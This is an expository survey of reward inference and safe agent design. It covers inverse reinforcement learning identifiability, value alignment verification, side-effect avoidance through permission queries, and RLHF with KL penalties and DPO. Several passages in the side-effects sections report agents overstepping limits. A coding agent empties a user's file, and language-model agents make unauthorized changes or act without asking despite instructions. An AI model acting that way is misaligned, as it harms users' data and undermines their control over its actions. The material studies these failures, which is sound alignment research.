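Skalse and Abate examine how much a person's behavior reveals about their reward under three common behavioral models, which are assumptions about how the reward produces the person's policy. In the optimality model, the person always picks a best action. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistently the person picks better actions. In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictable action choices. If either of the last two models is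 exactly right and the whole policy is known, every reward that fits the policy ranks all policies correctly. This is possible because the person makes bad choices less often than mediocre ones, which shows how the two compare. Optimal behavior doesn't include such mistakes, so except in trivial environments, it fits several rewards that agree on the best policy but rank the others differently.

Ambiguity about a reward that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a reward includes a bonus of 9 for arriving in town and a penalty of 10 the next day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so behaviour can't reveal whether the reward includes them. The same is true of a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000. If the discount factor becomes 0.91, the penalty outweighs the bonus, and the larger pair lowers the value of each visit by 100.

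### The assumed link between values and behavior

The same arithmetic explains why IRL is so sensitive to a wrong behavioral model. Suppose the driver's real discount factor is 0.91 and the algorithm assumes 0.9. At 0.9 the bonus and charge cancel, so the algorithm can return a reward that contains an enormous bonus-and-charge pair and still fits the data. At 0.91 they don't quite cancel, and the difference can outweigh everything the driver cares about.

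Skalse and Abate make this general. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Their results for the Boltzmann and causal entropy models are:

| Error in the behavioral model | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Wrong β, or wrong weight on the entropy bonus | The inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly |
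| Wrong discount factor, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
| Wrong transition probabilities, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5, if the reward may depend on the next state |
| Observed policy slightly off | No guarantee of any distance below 1 |

The first row holds because a wrong β only rescales the reward. The last row is clearest when someone is almost indifferent. A driver who takes the coast road on 50.1 percent of days slightly prefers it, and one who takes it on 49.9 percent slightly prefers the hills. After 1,000 days, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an observer can easily infer the wrong preference.

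These worst-case theorems show that an algorithm could return a terrible reward while fitting the data. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards might avoid this. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed rewards, but warn that the true reward has to remain among them. In a longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behavior caused large errors, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors. These results are more encouraging than the theorems, but they don't provide a guarantee.

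An obvious alternative is to learn the behavioral model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone cannot support this, even with unlimited data. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The data reveal only the policy p(R). Many pairs produce the same policy:

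- The driver values town and plans well.
- The driver hates town and plans perversely, always doing the worst thing by their own lights.
- The driver values nothing and goes to town regardless.
- The driver looks only one step ahead and values doing exactly what they in fact do.

The perverse pair exists for any person. The opposite planner −p treats each reward as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Pairing −p with the opposite reward −R therefore produces the same behavior as the original pair, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). More observations can't distinguish the two pairs, because they agree in every situation.

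When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple, and simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact reverse. The last two pairs on the list are close to the simplest possible, since they need little more than a description of the policy. A realistic pair probably needs more, because it has to record how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true pair the shortest description.

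They also give a more natural example. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

### Ways to narrow the answer

People do routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, and propose building a minimal set of these into the algorithm. For instance, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the perverse driver, but other assumptions would be needed to exclude the driver who values doing exactly what they do. Such assumptions cannot be checked against the data,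 so somebody has to choose them. However, people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about the independence axiom from the previous section, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

More realistic psychological models help inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) account for ordinary biases. Researchers have built IRL methods for people who discount the near future too steeply or who dislike risk. Others have tried to learn the biases from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate report that this has run into significant practical difficulties.

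Once a behavioral model is chosen, richer data can narrow the range of possible rewards. If the driver pays a toll of 0.5 to reach town but refuses one of 1.5, the gap between R(T) and R(D) lies between those numbers. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity in this way. Asking people to compare outcomes adds further constraints, but their answers are also behavior, so using them still requires an assumption about how they relate to what people want. The reward models used to train language models depend on such an assumption.

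For some purposes, the ambiguity does not matter. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A learner whose expected feature totals match the expert's then earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so it doesn't have to find them. Ziebart and colleagues' method has the same guarantee because it also requires the totals to match. This works well for imitation, but the learner also copies the expert's errors, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the features leave out. If taxi drivers also care about quiet streets but no feature records noise, the learner may choose noisier streets than the drivers would, even if it matches every recorded feature.

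### Checking a robot's reward

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask whether a robot that already has a reward will behave optimally by the person's reward, which can be an easier question to answer. They compare this to a driving test. The robot is exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the person's, even if the two rewards differ.

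Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Let w′ be the robot's weights, and let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and then following the person's best policy. If a is a best action in state s by the person's reward and b is not, the robot should agree:

w′·(Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0.

Each such inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Weights that lie in all the half-spaces are guaranteed to be aligned. The tester computes the inequalities once, removes the redundant ones with a linear program, and can then check any number of robots without working out what each would do.

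For example, suppose a delivery robot has three ways to reach a front door. The path takes 6 minutes and crosses no lawn. The edge route takes 4 minutes and crosses 1 meter of lawn, and the direct route takes 3 minutes and crosses 5 meters. The owner's weights are −1 per minute and −1 per meter, so the routes score −6, −5 and −8, and the edge route is best. For a robot with weights w₁ per minute and w₂ per meter, subtracting the features of each rejected route from those of the edge route gives two inequalities:

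−2w₁ + w₂ > 0 (edge beats path)

w₁ − 4w₂ > 0 (edge beats direct)

Together they say that a meter of lawn must cost the robot more than a quarter of a minute and less than two minutes.

| Robot's weights (w₁, w₂) | Edge minus path | Edge minus direct | Route taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | Edge | Pass |
| (−1, −0.1) | 1.9 | −0.6 | Direct | Fail |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | 11 | Path | Fail |
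| (−1, −2) | 0 | 7 | Edge or path | Fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Any | Fail |

The first robot passes although it cares half as much about the lawn as the owner does. The strict inequalities exclude the zero reward, which was a problem for IRL, and any robot that is indifferent between the best route and a worse one. The test can be too strict when the owner has several equally good options, because a robot that reliably picks one of them may still fail.

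A pass also applies only to the environment that produced the inequalities. A robot with weights of −1 and −0.26 passes here. If a new gate opens a route that takes 1 minute and crosses 12 meters of lawn, the robot will take it, because its weights give that route −4.12 and the edge route −4.26. The owner scores the new route at −13. Brown and colleagues prove that two well-chosen test environments can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to construct any environment and observe the robot's entire policy in each.

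The exact test rests on several other assumptions:

- The person can state their own reward, or at least its consequences.
- The person's reward and the robot's are weighted sums of the same known features.
- The robot acts optimally for its reward.
- The robot reveals its weights, rewards, values or preferences between trajectories, and does so truthfully.

A tester who can only ask what the robot would do in a given state cannot verify its alignment exactly, because a robot that sometimes acts at random may do something else next time. Brown and colleagues offer approximate tests for this case, but these sometimes pass misaligned robots.

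When people cannot state their reward, a computer can build an approximate test from their comparisons. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every sample reward correctly, and one of them needed six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 percent. Writing the inequalities requires knowing what the person values, so the test has the same difficulties as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) whenever that knowledge has to come from behavior.

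## Avoiding side effects with linear programming and questions to the user

Brown and colleagues' test of a robot's reward needs someone who can say what the person values. A cautious agent needs less information, because it only has to know which things it may change and can ask about the others.

An agent that pursues one goal may damage things nobody mentioned. A housekeeping robot cleaning the floors will also open doors and move furniture, and an open door may let the cat out. Researchers call such unrequested changes side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an objective about one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the others. Designers could try to list everything the agent should leave alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna,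 Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares this task to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action does not change.

Current systems have the same problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again on a second run. The coding agent prevents the repetition by emptying the source file. Frontier agents completed an average of 95 percent of 150 such tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the harm in question. The researchers reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed them and caused harm, so these figures are not base rates.

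### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, replace "don't surprise the user" with the stricter and more precise rule "change nothing without explicit permission". They describe each state by a list of features, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and whether each carpet is clean. Features the agent knows it may change are free, those it knows it may not change are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

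This rule adds one type of constraint to the planning program over discounted visits:

x(s,a) = 0 for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The program is still linear, and no amount of reward can make up for violating a constraint. If it has a solution, that solution is the best plan that never changes such a feature, provided the model of the world is right.

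In the paper's running example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Other routes go through a closed door, and two of these also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. Suppose the carpet route takes 6 minutes, the route that moves box 1 takes 9, the one that moves box 2 takes 10, and the one around all the boxes takes 14. A detour that changes nothing takes 20. If the carpet, boxes and door are all unknown, the robot takes the detour, which is safe but may leave the user wondering why it took so long.

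### Which features are worth asking about

The house has three doors, three boxes and a carpet, and few users would want to answer a question about each of the seven for a task involving a switch. Zhang and colleagues call an unknown feature relevant if the best plan under some combination of permissions would change it. One could find the relevant features by solving a linear program for each of the 128 combinations, but their algorithm usually solves far fewer.

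It first plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The algorithm then locks the carpet and plans again, which brings in box 1 and the door. It continues with combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear:

| Features locked | Best route | Minutes | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | 6 | Carpet |
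| Carpet | Move box 1 | 9 | Box 1, door |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2 | 10 | Box 2, door |
| Carpet, door | Detour | 20 | None |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Around the boxes | 14 | Door |

The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but these five programs are enough. If extra locks don't affect anything that an earlier plan changes, that plan is still the best and there is no need to solve again. For example, locking only box 1 doesn't affect the carpet route. The third box and the other two doors never appear, so the robot never asks about them. In the worst case, though, the number of programs doubles with each relevant feature.

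### Choosing the questions by minimax regret

Suppose the user will tolerate one interruption, in which the robot may ask about k features. The robot has no probabilities for the answers. Planning for the worst case doesn't help it choose which features to ask about, because the worst answer to every question is "no", which leaves it on the detour.

Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret instead. They define regret as the time the robot could have saved by asking about a different set of k features. For each possible query, their algorithm finds the permissions that make regret largest. It then picks the query with the smallest maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier had already applied minimax regret to planning with uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), using linear and mixed-integer programs. They argued that optimizing the worst-case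 value makes plans too conservative.

With k = 2, three of the possible queries compare as follows:

| Query | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only box 1 and the door are free, so the robot takes 14 minutes instead of 9 | 5 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Only box 1 and the door are free, so the robot takes 20 minutes instead of 9 | 11 |
| Box 1 and door | Only the carpet is free, so the robot takes 20 minutes instead of 6 | 14 |

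The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, because permission to move box 1 is useless if the robot doesn't know whether it may open the door.

The algorithm can stop after these three of the six possible pairs. It starts with the query about the carpet and the door. The route that produces that query's worst case changes box 1, so the algorithm adds box 1 to the features it considers. The worst cases of the two new pairs involve only the carpet, box 1 and the door. Zhang and colleagues prove that once this happens, no query that includes any other feature can do better, so the robot can ignore box 2.

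They also prove a rule for comparing queries directly, based on the route that produces the first query's worst case. If a second query asks about none of that route's features, or only about ones the first query also covers, the second query's maximum regret is at least as large as the first's. A query about the carpet and box 2 covers neither box 1 nor the door, so its maximum regret must be at least 5. In some layouts, the algorithm still has to evaluate every query despite these shortcuts.

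Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated 6-by-6 grids, each with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot travels from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner. Crossing a carpet carries no penalty and crossing any other cell carries a penalty of up to 1, so the robot's best route generally crosses carpets, but a carpet-free path along the edge always exists. The algorithm matched a brute-force search over the relevant features and scaled much better with k. A greedy heuristic, which repeatedly adds the features of the route with the largest current regret, did about as well for small k but worse for larger k. When k approached the number of carpets, even random queries did well because there were few different queries to choose from. The algorithm's advantage was greatest with 10 relevant carpets and k = 4, which allows 210 different queries.

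The experiment scored methods by the same regret that the algorithm provably minimizes, so no other method could have beaten it. The results are more informative about how much time the shortcuts save and when a heuristic that needs less computation is good enough. The experiment had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people would find the questions easy to answer.

### Finding a safe plan or proving there is none

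The method above improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without one. Standing still would be safe but useless, so the plan must also spend a minimum discounted time in goal states. The problem is then constraint satisfaction, in which the robot looks for any plan that meets both requirements, or for a proof that none exists. It asks about one feature at a time and tries to keep the expected number of questions low, given each feature's probability of being free.

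Their version of the house has only three plans, which change {carpet}, {box 1, door} and {box 2, door}. A plan is safe only if everything it changes is free. To see which refusals would rule out all the plans, they borrow a concept from linear programming. An irreducible infeasible set is a set of features that blocks every plan when all of them are locked and everything else is free, but stops doing so as soon as any one of them is free. The house has two such sets, {carpet, door} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. The robot can stop asking in two situations:

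- It knows of a free feature in every infeasible set, so a safe plan exists.
- It knows of a locked feature in every plan, so no safe plan exists, and it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

A good question makes progress toward both outcomes. The simpler of the paper's two main scoring rules adds two products. The first is the probability that a feature is free times the share of infeasible sets that contain it. The second is the probability that the feature is locked times the share of plans that change it. If every probability is one half, the carpet scores 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67. The door scores 0.58 and each box 0.42, so the robot asks about the carpet first. If the user refuses, it asks about the door and then, if necessary, the boxes. On average it asks 1.9 questions.

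In random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both scoring rules needed almost as few questions as the optimal strategy. Computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the scoring rules were much faster.

The paper computes the infeasible sets with a shortcut that looks for sets sharing exactly one feature with each plan. This works for the house example but fails for three plans that change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Locking features 1 and 2 blocks all three plans, but the shortcut misses this set because it shares two features with the first plan. The shortcut finds no infeasible sets here, so the stopping rule would wrongly imply that a safe plan exists. Computing the sets from their definition avoids the error.

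### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Users also reveal constraints by how they do a task themselves. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that a demonstrator takes the most efficient route the rules allow, so any more efficient route must break a rule.

In the house with the 14-minute route, suppose the user goes around the boxes and through the door. Let u be 1 if changing a feature is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The demonstration shows that u(door) = 0, and the three faster routes give:

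u(carpet) ≥ 1

u(box 1) + u(door) ≥ 1

u(box 2) + u(door) ≥ 1

The only solution forbids dirtying the carpet and moving either box, so one demonstration settles all four features. But this inference assumes that the user cares only about time. If the user left the boxes alone because they were heavy, the robot has wrongly concluded that moving them is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues apply this idea to regions of space. They divide the space into cells, give each cell a 0-or-1 variable marking it safe or unsafe, and sample trajectories that achieve a better objective value than the demonstrations. The resulting integer program requires every cell on a demonstration to be safe and at least one cell on each sampled trajectory to be unsafe. In a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible regions, and adding the sampled trajectories reduced this to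 three.

More demonstrations can't separate those three, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt. In general, the method can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within one step of the region's edge. A shortcut through the middle crosses several states still in doubt, so it shows only that at least one of them is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues infer constraints from demonstrations and take the cost function as known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward and takes the constraints as known. They assume a known cost function because a detour could otherwise reflect either a rule or a preference. They allow for imperfect demonstrations, and in a driving simulator they treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if it cost at least 10 percent less than the human's. The method also requires knowing the system's dynamics. They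 consider its reliance on a grid its largest shortcoming, because the grid scales poorly to constraints with more dimensions.

### What the constraints leave out

The guarantees cover only features included in the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot's model contains everything it needs to push the box quickly, but nothing about the rug getting dirty. Zhang and colleagues' program would therefore have no constraint against dirtying the rug, and the robot would not ask the user about it.

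The program restricts all changes to the features it includes, even welcome ones, so a robot that notices a spill needs permission to wipe it up. Zhang and colleagues respond mainly by allowing more detailed permissions. For example, a door might be revertible, so the robot may open it if it closes it again before finishing. This can change which questions are best to ask. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so asking about the carpet is more useful than asking whether the door may stay open.

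More detailed permissions also mean more combinations to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest using approximate searches or grouping similar features, such as boxes, if the user's answer is sure to be the same for each. They point out that approximations in choosing questions don't weaken the safety guarantee, because the final plan still changes only features that the agent knows are free. Keeping the constraint separate from the search for questions therefore has an advantage, since a poor approximation might waste the user's time but can't lead to a change without permission.

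The program also compares each feature with its initial value, no matter what changed it. Zhang and colleagues assume that only the robot changes things. Without that assumption, a vase broken by the cat would violate the constraint, so the robot would have to guard the vase or might have no safe plan. Under the assumption, the model can't represent harm from inaction. If a bath will overflow unless the robot turns off the tap, the water in the model stays at its present level.

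Finally, the method treats the user's answers as correct. The 2020 paper assumes that the user understands the features, and neither paper models a mistaken answer. For example, a user might allow the robot to cross the carpet without knowing that its wheels are oily.

### Penalties on side effects

Many other methods subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. In the house, a penalty of 10 minutes per changed feature would not keep the robot off the carpet, because the 6-minute route across it would count as 16 minutes, less than the 20-minute detour. The penalty would have to exceed 14 minutes. Unlike a strict prohibition, a penalty lets an agent choose the least damaging plan when every plan changes something.

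The designer also has to decide what to penalize. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on irreversible actions treats breaking an egg the same as setting the kitchen on fire. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so it incurs the penalty anyway and then has no reason to avoid further damage. They instead reward the robot for remaining able to do possible future tasks. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses some of this reward.

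This can give the robot a reason to take away a person's lunch, because eating it would also make some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that this works in deterministic environments, but leave the choice of default open. Their definition of side effects also excludes bad outcomes of the default, including harm from inaction, because they say the agent doesn't cause them.

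*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that such methods protect the agent's own options. Klassen and colleagues instead count how many of other agents' goals a plan would make unachievable. In one example, a robot truck leaves oil wherever it drives. Its direct route blocks three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have, while a route with some cleaning along the way blocks only one.

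Saisubramanian and colleagues address side effects that the original model leaves out. The agent learns a penalty from human feedback or its own exploration, then plans again. It puts its task first and reduces side effects only within a slack, the most task performance it may give up. They argue that a user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long. They criticize Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method for stopping when side effects are unavoidable, since some users would want the task done with as little damage as possible. They also propose that a person make small changes to the environment.

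These are reasonable answers for a dirty rug, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their methods to effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Learning from damage is a poor option when even the first mistake is unacceptable. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the priorities, so the agent pursues its own objective only among options acceptable to the person affected.

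### Permissions for language-model agents

Language-model agents rarely have a complete list of features, but a benchmark can supply a list of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Apart from minor bookkeeping, it counts any change outside the list as damage, which is close to treating unknown features as locked. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of runs included an unauthorized change. On ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two, the models acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, despite instructions to ask. People don't always agree on what is permitted. Human reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 sampled changes, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them.

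A policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Training can help when the rules are known and a program can check them. *RLVP* (2026) rewards the outcome and penalizes harmful steps, and reports almost no violations on controlled system-administration and customer-service tasks. Teaching agents to ask the user questions seems harder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained variants learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear.

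*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents have an incentive to go ahead when they should pause, partly because the usual evaluations measure how many tasks they complete. Such evaluations would count it as a failure when a robot correctly reports that no safe plan exists.

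## Training language models with a reward and a KL penalty

A list of features and permissions works for a household robot, but nobody can list everything that makes an answer clear, tactful or useful. People can still usually pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward and trains a language model to maximize that reward minus a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. This replaces the goal of answering as people would want with an optimization problem that has an exact solution.

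### From comparisons to a reward

Developers start with a model that predicts text and usually train it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale in different ways, and their scores drifted as the model changed, so the team asked them to choose the best response instead.

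To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and sets

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 percent chance. Like the Boltzmann model of behavior in inverse reinforcement learning, this preference model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference.

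The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over pairs of responses. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is convex in the rewards, but not in the weights of the network that produces them.

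Comparisons can't identify the reward completely, because adding the same amount to every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it doesn't change the best policy for the next step either, which is to

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over prompts x.

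Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before reward training. The coefficient β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence between them.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. A network trained on existing melodies produced tunes that wandered, so Jaques and colleagues rewarded a copy for following rules of music theory and penalized it for departing from the original. Listeners found the new melodies more pleasing. The researchers kept the penalty because they did not fully trust hand-written rewards, though they did not want to rely on the data alone either. They also note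 that Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method is a form of KL control with a flat prior.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to language models trained on human comparisons, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, since people judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

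Without the KL penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment repeated words such as "easily" and "instantly" instead of forming sentences. When the penalty was added, training on 5,000 comparisons was enough for raters to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent of the time for vivid description. But the penalty keeps text fluent regardless of what the reward favors. In one run, a bug reversed the reward while the penalty still kept the text close to natural language, and the model wrote fluent text of the kind raters were told to rate lowest.

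Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training would need the KL penalty even if the reward were perfect. A model that maximizes expected reward alone always gives the top-scoring response, so its responses can vary only when there are exact ties.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the usual way to estimate the penalty without summing over all possible responses. The model generates a response, and the program subtracts the reference policy's log probability for that response from the model's own. The average of this difference over many sampled responses estimates the KL divergence. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then maximizes the reward minus β times the difference.

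### The best policy in closed form

The exact optimum takes only a few lines of algebra. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

summed over all responses y. Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are positive but generally don't sum to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

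π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z π*(y) for the product, the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Writing the prompt x back in gives π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

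Suppose a model can give three responses to a question, with the following probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Detailed | 0.099 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unusual | 0.001 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.007 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.90 × 1, 0.099 × 2.72 and 0.001 × 2,981, or about 0.90, 0.27 and 2.98. Dividing each by their sum, 4.15, gives the probabilities in the table. The unusual response goes from 0.1% of answers to about 72%. At β = 4, its weight grows only by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, so it stays rare. Expected reward rises from 0.107 under the reference policy to 5.81 at β = 1, but only to 0.18 at β = 4.

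A response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z. That threshold is 1.42 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 4, so the detailed response loses probability at β = 1 and gains it at β = 4. The calculation is the same whether the unusual response is brilliant or the reward model has scored it wrongly, and such scoring errors cause many of the failures that occur despite the penalty.

### Direct preference optimization

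Z is easy to compute for three responses but not for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. They solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. In the example at β = 1, the log ratio is 6.58 for the unusual response and −1.42 for the short one. These differ by 8, as do the two rewards.

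Replacing π* with the model in training turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

−log sigmoid( β log( π(winner) / π_ref(winner) ) − β log( π(loser) / π_ref(loser) ) ).

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model and doesn't require the model to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function corresponds to some language model in this way, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

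The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of direct comparisons.

The two methods share an ideal solution but aren't equivalent on real data. If a dataset contains one comparison between two responses, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so training a sufficiently flexible model will push the rejected response's probability toward zero whatever β is. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) attributes this kind of problem to DPO's lack of an explicit regularizer and cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO may converge to a degenerate distribution. It also reports that experiments commonly find RLHF outperforms DPO, contrary to the 2023 results.

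### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result to sum to 1, giving a posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The best policy is then the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the reference policy writes only two texts, equally often, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3, the best policy writes them 75 and 25 percent of the time.

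On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while having no penalty amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth. The analogy is looser for a reward learned from comparisons, because such a reward isn't the log probability of any particular event and because developers choose β, whereas people don't choose how strong ordinary evidence is.

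Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it. A bad result may mean that the target was wrong or that training didn't reach it, and the remedies differ. A developer can also approximate the target without reinforcement learning, by sampling from the reference policy and discarding unacceptable text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to an agent's whole trajectory to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

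Korbak and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL penalty makes the model collapse, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little help with practical choices such as training settings.

### How much data the problem needs

The penalty also makes the problem easier to learn. By the derivation above, a policy π has an objective value exactly β KL(π‖π*) below the optimum. If π is the best policy for a slightly wrong reward, this shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error. With n comparisons, the error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n.

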